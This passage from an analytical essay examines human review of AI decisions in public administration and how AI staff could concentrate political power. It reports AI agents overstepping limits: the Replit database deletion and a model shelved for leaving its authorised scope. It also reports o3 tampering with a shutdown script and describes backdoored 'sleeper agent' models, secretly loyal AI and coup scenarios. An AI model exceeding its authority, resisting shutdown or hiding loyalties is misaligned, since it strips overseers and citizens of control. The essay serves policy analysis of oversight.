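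Reviewers did better at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm gives each call a risk score. A technical fault made some scores wrong for a time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the system. They had their own information from the call and the family's records, and had done the job before the county introduced the algorithm. The paper also cites research in which people relied less on automation when they had to answer for their decisions.

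Evidence from real workplaces that use language models is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' cases for specialists. The researchers found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without this help, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying, but doesn't show that they would have caught a serious mistake.

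### When review makes things worse

A reviewer can catch most of an AI's mistakes and still make the results worse. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrules. Review reduces the total number of mistakes only if

w × (1 − e) < c × e, which is the same as w < c × e / (1 − e)

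Suppose the AI gets 5 per cent of cases wrong and the reviewer corrects 60 per cent of those. In 10,000 cases, that removes 300 of the 500 mistakes. But if the reviewer also overrules 5 per cent of the right decisions, that adds 475 new ones. The review reduces the total number of mistakes only if the reviewer overrules less than about 3.2 per cent of the right decisions. If the AI improves until only 1 per cent of its decisions are wrong, and the reviewer still corrects 60 per cent of those, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent.

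So the better the AI gets, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. But the formula counts all mistakes equally. A reviewer who prevents one family from losing its home and wrongly delays three bus passes has increased the number of mistakes but probably done more good than harm. This is a reason to reserve human review for decisions that could ruin someone.

### What the law requires a person to be able to do

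Of Green's 41 documents, 20 restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful" precisely.

The best known of these restrictions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, allows fully automated decisions with serious effects only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In cases of contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Somebody must therefore be able to reopen the case and change the decision, but the person has to know to ask, and the harm may have begun by then.

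An agency could try to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign every decision. European guidance says that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The EU's highest court narrowed the loophole further in 2023, when it ruled that a German credit score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it.

Regulators have also suggested treating a decision as fully automated if the human almost always agrees with the software. The problem, as Green points out, is that if a system needs frequent correction, the agency should fix it or stop using it, and if it doesn't, reviewers would have to overrule good decisions to show that they were exercising judgment.

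Britain has relaxed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations leave most significant decisions to software without one of Article 22's three justifications, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. These duties apply unless a person was meaningfully involved in the original decision. Because the Act makes it easier to decide without a person, oversight depends more on whoever reviews complaints afterwards.

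The EU's AI Act gives the fullest description of what an overseer needs. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including many that public bodies use for benefits and asylum. Makers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, watch for faults, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, overrule it and stop the system. An agency that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as benefits and asylum, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

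Even when Article 14 applies, complying with it doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch mistakes. According to research Green cites, automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. Explanations don't reliably help either, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that they can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. The power to stop the system is more promising because it doesn't depend on spotting mistakes file by file.

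A duty to review can also shift the blame onto the reviewers. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators had been careless, but they hadn't chosen the software. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) mentions that reviewers may follow the computer's advice because they lack the time, context or skills to decide for themselves, or because they want to reduce their own responsibility.

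### Checking the system instead of every case

Green wants institutions to take over most of the job that policies now give to individual reviewers. Before using an algorithm in important decisions, an agency would have to explain in public why it was suitable, show evidence that any human review would work, and get democratic approval. This would delay each system once instead of delaying every case, which is worthwhile if the system decides thousands of cases a day. It would also give opponents a new veto point, which they could use to block a system that performed better than the staff.

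Colorado has shown how an agency can collect such evidence. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a language-model tool that suggested follow-up questions for staff who decide unemployment claims. Staff rated it highly, and its questions were better than those in old files. But in a randomised trial on past claims, staff who used it worked no better or faster than staff who didn't, though it may have made them more consistent. Without the control group, the staff ratings and the quality of the questions would have given the agency good reason to buy the tool.

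The same programme already has two forms of oversight that don't require a second person to read every case. State and federal teams review a random sample of decisions each quarter, and claimants and employers can appeal to a judge. Both exist to check human officials, but an agency could also apply them to AI. Quarterly audits would be too slow for software that decides 10,000 cases a day, but the agency could run them daily.

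Appeals and samples catch different mistakes. Someone who wrongly receives money will rarely appeal, and many people who wrongly lose it don't know how to. A random sample of files includes both groups, but it doesn't help the people it misses. An agency needs both, and somebody has to compare the successful appeals to see if they share a cause.

An agency could also let AI approve claims alone, so that those claimants get an answer immediately, and have a person review every refusal before it takes effect. If the AI recommends refusing 30 per cent of the 10,000 claims, 42 reviewers could spend five minutes on each. The reviewers would still be prone to automation bias, and the agency would need to sample approved claims separately to find wrongful payments.

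The power to suspend an AI system is of little use if nobody else can do its work. If the agency has kept only the three people who read the daily sample, switching off the AI leaves them with 10,000 cases a day. Even at five minutes a case, they would have a backlog of nearly 49,000 after a working week. A manager in that position will hesitate to stop a system that is wrong in one case in a hundred. To make the threat of suspension credible, the agency must keep enough trained staff, or an older system, to handle at least the urgent cases.

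### What agencies have in place

Public bodies are used to approving a project once rather than monitoring it continuously. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) identifies five tasks for an agency that uses AI agents: dividing responsibility between departments, testing agents before use, securing them against attack, seeing what they are doing, and having someone independent audit the whole arrangement.

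Schmitz and colleagues compared this list with what six German officials, each from a different agency, told them about existing practice. Separate data protection and security units can veto a project, but they usually get involved only when something changes, such as a new type of data. Some officials shrank their projects in advance to avoid a dispute. Only one of the six described a body specifically for AI that had formal authority. The researchers suggest giving much of the daily oversight to the departments that use the agents, with some central control. Those departments know the work best, but the officials said that staff were already overloaded. Six interviews can't show how common any of this is.

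Market Connections' *From Adoption to Accountability* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of the more than 200 US federal technology executives surveyed in March called oversight frameworks essential for AI agents.

| Arrangement | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Logs of all AI actions | 89% |
| Documented policy for escalating problems | 84% |
| Framework for continuous monitoring | 30% |
| Documented procedure for shutting the AI down | 29% |
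| Policy for testing before use | 20% |
| Framework for responding to incidents | 8% |
| Framework for overseeing suppliers | 6% |

The contrast between logs and monitoring is the most worrying part, because logs protect people only if someone reads them. The 29 per cent figure for shutdown procedures is less alarming, because most respondents had no agents to shut down yet. Only 15 per cent had even partly introduced agents, and another 22 per cent were running a pilot.

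The survey's figures are shares of respondents, so they don't show how many agencies have each arrangement. ServiceNow, which sponsored the survey, sells software for managing AI and benefits from the impression that agencies need it. *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (GovExec, 2026) reports that 79 per cent of respondents also said a person must approve every action an agent takes with the most critical data, such as in an emergency response. Waiting for each approval could make the agent very slow in emergencies, when speed matters most.

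MeriTalk, a news outlet for government technology, describes a survey of 100 federal decision-makers in which 94 per cent considered their organisations prepared on security and oversight, but only 35 per cent had defined when a human must review the AI's work or take over. This is hard to reconcile with the 84 per cent who reported escalation policies in the other survey. The questions probably differed, and some respondents in one survey may have answered yes because they had a general policy for computer failures.

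### Whether AI staff keep to their instructions

Reviewing decisions also relies on the AI doing only the job its users gave it. Patel assumes this when he describes an automated firm, and so does Shulman when he writes about loyal AI experts.

Current systems don't yet justify that confidence. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Testing caught the problem in this case, but a government that uses AI as staff needs it to respect limits in situations that nobody tested.

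An AI that exceeds its authority doesn't necessarily have an agenda of its own. A keen assistant might open a colleague's locked files just to please the boss by finishing a report sooner. In a company this may only be embarrassing, but in a public office the law often sets such limits, for example by allowing officials to look at tax records for only one purpose. A minister who wants the work done lawfully therefore has a principal-agent problem with any assistant that cares only about finishing it.

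An instruction is weak protection if the agent can ignore it. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database after he had told it to change nothing. The agent was technically able to delete the data, so the instruction was the only safeguard. An off switch is also weak protection if the agent can tamper with it. Palisade Research found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model interfered with a script for shutting it down in 7 of 100 test runs, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Both cases involve older models, but the off switch has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, whichever model it uses.

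Human oversight becomes a more pressing problem at scale. Suppose a health minister has ten thousand AI assistants and each takes 100 actions a day. If one action in a million exceeds their authority, an assistant will overstep about once a day. Checking every action for five minutes would take nearly 14,000 human reviewers, which is more than the number of assistants.

Limiting what an agent can do is more practical. An agent that renews trade licences needs to read the company register but not to edit it, and an agent that pays benefits can have a daily limit that only a person can raise. Such limits work even if the agent misunderstands its instructions or a criminal takes control of it. They are easy to set for a narrow job. But an agent that coordinates several departments, as Abu Dhabi's advisers imagine, needs much wider access to be useful, and each limit may force it to stop and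 wait for an official.

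## What happens to political power when officials are replaced

When an AI agent has to wait for an official, that official has a chance to refuse. Rulers can't collect taxes, arrest people or count votes by themselves, so they rely on many people, any of whom may say no, work slowly, talk to a journalist or testify in court years later. Amodei points out that even dictators depend on humans to carry out their orders, and that humans are often unwilling to go beyond a certain point. AI staff would have no such limit unless somebody built one in.

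### When officials refuse and when they obey

In September 1972 John Dean, President Richard Nixon's White House counsel, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in his safe and in 1973 gave it to a congressional committee, which found no sign that the service had acted on it. Nixon's attempts to misuse tax audits later appeared in the articles of impeachment that the House Judiciary Committee approved.

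Walters had several advantages. The White House couldn't audit anyone without his staff, his own superior backed him, and Congress was willing to listen.

Many officials obey even orders to commit murder. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his men to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. He offered to excuse those who didn't feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, who reconstructed the day from later interrogations, only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at first. Others avoided shooting once the killing had begun, but the battalion still murdered about 1,500 people that day. The men who refused faced no serious penalty, but they didn't stop the massacre because others were available to carry it out.

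Exposure can also come too late to help the victims. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq among the scandals that came out because conscientious employees spoke up. Soldiers had already committed the crimes in both cases, and the leaks did more to limit what the government could do next than to help the victims.

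### How AI could make a coup easier

A rough calculation shows why the number of people involved matters. If a secret, unlawful operation needs 200 people, and each has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

If AI does the work of 195 of the 200 officials, and each of the remaining five has a 2 per cent chance of refusing an order, the chance that at least one refuses falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. This assumes that people decide independently, which the Józefów massacre shows is too hopeful, since people take their cue from those around them. Copies of one AI system are even less independent, so if one will carry out an order, the rest probably will too.

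Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) develop this concern in the Forethought paper *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, but that AI able to outperform human experts could end that need, and they describe several ways this could happen.

In the simplest scenario, a head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, justifying each replacement as a way to save money or keep up with a foreign rival. Once enough of the army and the civil service consisted of such systems, he could ignore an election result without needing any general's support.

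Someone inside an AI company could also train a system to be secretly loyal to them, so that it behaves normally in tests but serves them when it matters. Governments might then install the system in their armed forces without knowing about the loyalty. If AI systems help build their successors, the loyalty could spread to later models.

The head of a leading AI company, or a few officials working with it, could also gain power if they alone had access to the best system. They could set millions of copies to work on hacking, weapons and political strategy before rivals had anything comparable. Amodei, who runs such a company, includes AI companies among those who might misuse AI to take power, though he finds it "somewhat awkward" to say so.

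Some experimental evidence supports the idea of hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer can hide a simple trigger in a model, but not that a developer could hide something as complex as a plan to take over a country.

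The larger assumption is that AI can replace nearly everyone whose cooperation a coup needs. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin in the Kapp Putsch, but civil servants refused to cooperate, workers went on a general strike, and the coup collapsed within days. Software that only did office work would have replaced the civil servants, but the plotters would still have needed people to run the trains and power stations. Replacing those workers too would require capable robots as well as advanced AI.

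Restricting access to dangerous AI can also make a coup easier. Keeping a powerful hacking system from the public protects people from criminals, but it means only the company and the officials it trusts can use the system. O'Keefe and colleagues list this trade-off among the questions researchers have yet to answer.

### A president in every office

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes a change that could begin much sooner and wouldn't require a coup. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, learned how hard the federal bureaucracy is to govern when he worked at the US Department of Justice. The bureaucracy has nearly 3 million employees, and he estimates that even the most policy-minded president has time for only 20 or 30 major issues, so officials decide the rest. President Harry Truman predicted that his successor, General Dwight Eisenhower, would give orders from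 the Oval Office and nothing would happen.

AI could change this by acting as what Rozenshtein calls a "cognitive proxy". The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts, then have it check every memo and recommendation in the government. The model could supply a presidential opinion on wetland permits or organic food labels, subjects the president may never have thought about. Staff would occasionally show him a few of its decisions to see if he agreed.

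Rozenshtein thinks American law would allow much of this. The "unitary executive" theory holds that the Constitution gives the president control over all executive decisions, and the Supreme Court has increasingly accepted it. Federal employees also have little right to privacy in their work emails. He notes that DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. He sees no technical barrier to screening other messages for dissent.

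In his lecture he says that today's tools could do all this, or will be able to within a few years. He is a little more cautious in his later summary for Executive Functions, a newsletter about presidential power, where he says that the AI of the next three to five years will, or at least could, massively increase the president's control.

But a model can't learn the president's opinion on organic labels if he doesn't have one. It would have to predict one, and the prediction would depend on whoever chose the training material and decided which cases to show him. Some of the power now held by thousands of officials would therefore go to the few people who manage the model, and the president would have a new principal-agent problem with them. Power would still be highly concentrated, though not necessarily in the president's hands.

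DiNapoli (2026), responding to the lecture, considers how a model centred on the Oval Office could affect government records as well as decisions. A court reviewing a permit refusal might then need both the White House's prompts and the agency's.

Supporters of the unitary executive could welcome the cognitive proxy as a gain for democracy, because voters elect the president but not the officials. Rozenshtein sets out this argument but regards the result as absurd. Voters also elect Congress, which writes the laws that officials apply, so an official who tells the president that a statute forbids something is defending a decision that elected legislators made.

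AI could also enforce laws more strictly than the legislature expected. If inspectors catch 2 per cent of violations and the fine is $1,000, each violation costs the offender $20 on average. Software that catches every violation raises the average to $1,000, a fiftyfold increase without a vote in the legislature. Rozenshtein worries that the president could defend this as simply carrying out the law. Congress could lower the fine, but a president who liked the stricter enforcement could veto the change.

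### States that no longer need their citizens

Citizens could also lose power without any president or general trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Workers produce the wealth that governments tax, soldiers defend the country, and most people obey the law without being forced to. According to the paper, the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers encouraged governments to pay for schools and extend political rights.

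If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies and defend itself with machines, so strikes and tax revolts would put little pressure on it. Elections might continue, but politicians would have less to fear from ignoring the public between them, and companies made rich by AI could spend heavily to influence policy and public opinion. A country that kept people in charge out of principle might fall behind countries that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave people unable to secure even basic needs, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

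Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from economics. He argues that once the rich and powerful no longer depend on other people's labour, they will have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a basic income for those who have lost their jobs. He presents this as an unlikely extreme that deserves attention because it would be so bad.

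The historical part of the argument has good support, since governments often extended rights when they needed soldiers or workers. The argument also assumes that AI will replace people in nearly every role, and that it will keep improving while the institutions around it decay. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming such uninterrupted progress. AI companies need reliable electricity, chip factories and investors, which a society that was falling apart might not supply.

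It is also uncertain whether people lose their rights when the state stops needing them. Oil-producing countries offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves with oil money instead of taxing workers. Several Gulf monarchies do this and give their citizens little say. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. In a 2011 paper that followed countries over many decades, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make countries less democratic. Retired people are another counterexample. They do little paid work, yet governments are afraid to cut their pensions.

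Neither comparison closely matches the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe. Oil states still need officials and police, even if some come from abroad, and pensioners have children who work. Both examples suggest that established rights can outlast the need that helped create them, but not that those rights would survive if the state needed almost nobody.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states could lose their incentive to look after citizens, but sees little reason to think that all humans would lose power. If AI systems do what their owners want, it is hard to see how the people who run the leading governments and AI companies would be pushed aside. It considers coups a greater worry because they would concentrate power even more. This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but the vast majority of people, who run neither a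 government nor an AI company, could still lose power.

### The friction that delays a vaccine

These arguments conflict directly with the case for efficient government. Shulman's AI adviser would have helped the president overrule the CDC when it was holding up coronavirus tests. But a president who could overrule any agency that quickly could also have had the tax service investigate his opponents. Rozenshtein asks of bureaucratic friction, "what if that friction is a feature, not a bug?" Often it is both, because slow officials delay good orders as well as bad ones.

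Even when officials obey an unlawful order, the time they take to carry it out gives courts and journalists a chance to react. Suppose an agency unlawfully decides to cancel the benefits of 300,000 people, and opponents need ten days to get a court order against it. If staff can cancel 2,000 a day, 20,000 people lose their benefits before the court steps in. If AI can process the whole list in an afternoon, all 300,000 do. O'Keefe and colleagues add that people would then have to seek compensation, which is especially difficult when the federal government is responsible.

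A government could restore the lost time by, for example, legally requiring a ten-day wait before any mass cancellation took effect. The AI could still do its work in an afternoon, the court would have its ten days, and the wait would burden the agency very little. But people would die if a vaccine approval had to wait ten days during a pandemic, so the same rule shouldn't cover both decisions. The case for delay is strongest where the state takes away someone's money, liberty or vote, and weakest where it gives people something they are free to refuse.

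That distinction wouldn't settle every case. A refinery permit benefits its owner but may harm the neighbours, and a government under cyberattack can't wait ten days to disconnect a computer. Any workable law would need an emergency exception, which a president could abuse. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force in the United States.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

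Another approach is to build the official's refusal into the software, as Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen", loyal agents that would break the law for their users. They want developers to design agents that refuse to break the law, and suggest that governments should have to use such agents in high-stakes work. A different tax chief might have agreed to Dean's request, but a law-following agent in the tax service would have turned it down every time.

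The difficulty is deciding what the law says. The US Department of Justice has an office that writes legal opinions for the executive branch, and a president could tell his AI agents to treat those opinions as final. If the agents instead relied on their own interpretation, the company that trained them would gain much influence over what the government could do. An agent that refused whenever the law was uncertain would obstruct many legitimate policies. The proposal works best for plain crimes, such as faking an election result, where honest lawyers on both sides would agree. Many abuses are less obvious. A president could ask for audits of everyone who claims a certain deduction, knowing that his opponents claim it most.

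Besides refusing, Walters kept the evidence and gave it to Congress. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether government AI could report wrongdoing to Congress automatically. The reports would have to be very accurate, because if the health minister's 10,000 assistants take a million actions a day and wrongly report one action in 10,000, the legislature will receive 100 false alarms a day from a single ministry. A president would also have good reason to fear that the reports could expose military secrets.

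### Letting rivals inspect the AI

A law-following agent protects the public only if nobody has secretly changed it. To guard against coups, Shulman proposes in his 80,000 Hours interview that rival political parties jointly audit the AI systems that run the army and the police. Each party would have a reason to look hard for loyalty to the other. Changing the rules those systems follow would take a supermajority, so the party in power couldn't do it alone.

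Auditors would have to be able to find a concealed aim in the system. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue such an aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model and couldn't examine its internals or training data, did not. Opposition parties would therefore need much more access than an ordinary customer gets, as well as a way to check that the system they inspected is the one the army is running. Someone planning a coup would also try harder to hide the aim than the researchers did.

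How well a supermajority requirement works as a safeguard depends on the electoral system. In the US Senate, neither party has held two thirds of the seats since the 1960s, so the opposition could block a change. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats in 2010 with about 53 per cent of the vote, and used them to write a new constitution. The requirement can also make mistakes hard to correct, because a third of the legislature could block changes to the rules for police AI even if those rules turned out to be dangerous.

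### Giving courts, legislatures and the press their own AI

AI could also help the institutions that watch the executive. A congressional committee could use capable AI to read every contract a department signs, and a local newspaper could use it to compare thousands of police reports with court records. Amodei suggests that the most powerful military systems may need direct oversight from branches of government outside the executive. He mainly fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

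Those who oversee the executive need access to records as well as the intelligence to understand them. The executive decides what is secret, and an AI can't analyze documents the government withholds, however many others it reads. Congress also struggles to act as a single body, since many of its members belong to the president's party. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could be built to obey court orders automatically, which would help courts keep up with fast decisions. But the executive would still operate the system, so someone independent would need to check that the orders had reached it.

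### Who would have to agree

Most of these remedies require a law, and in the United States a president can veto limits on his own power. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of both houses of Congress. Rozenshtein, who says he is more confident in his diagnosis than in his solutions, observes that each party favors presidential power when it holds the presidency. Congress could instead attach conditions to the money it provides for AI, but a president might veto the budget too.

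AI companies could act without waiting for Congress by training their models to refuse to help with a coup and writing limits on domestic surveillance into their government contracts. But a refusal by one company achieves little if a competitor accepts the work. A company also can't withdraw a model it has already released for anyone to download, so, as Rozenshtein notes, Meta couldn't have stopped DOGE from using Llama.

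Agreement could be easier to reach before an election that either party might win. Both parties then have some reason to limit what the next president can do with AI, because that president may be an opponent. That reason weakens once one of them has won. In a country without competitive elections, the ruler would have to accept limits voluntarily, because no rival could force them on him.
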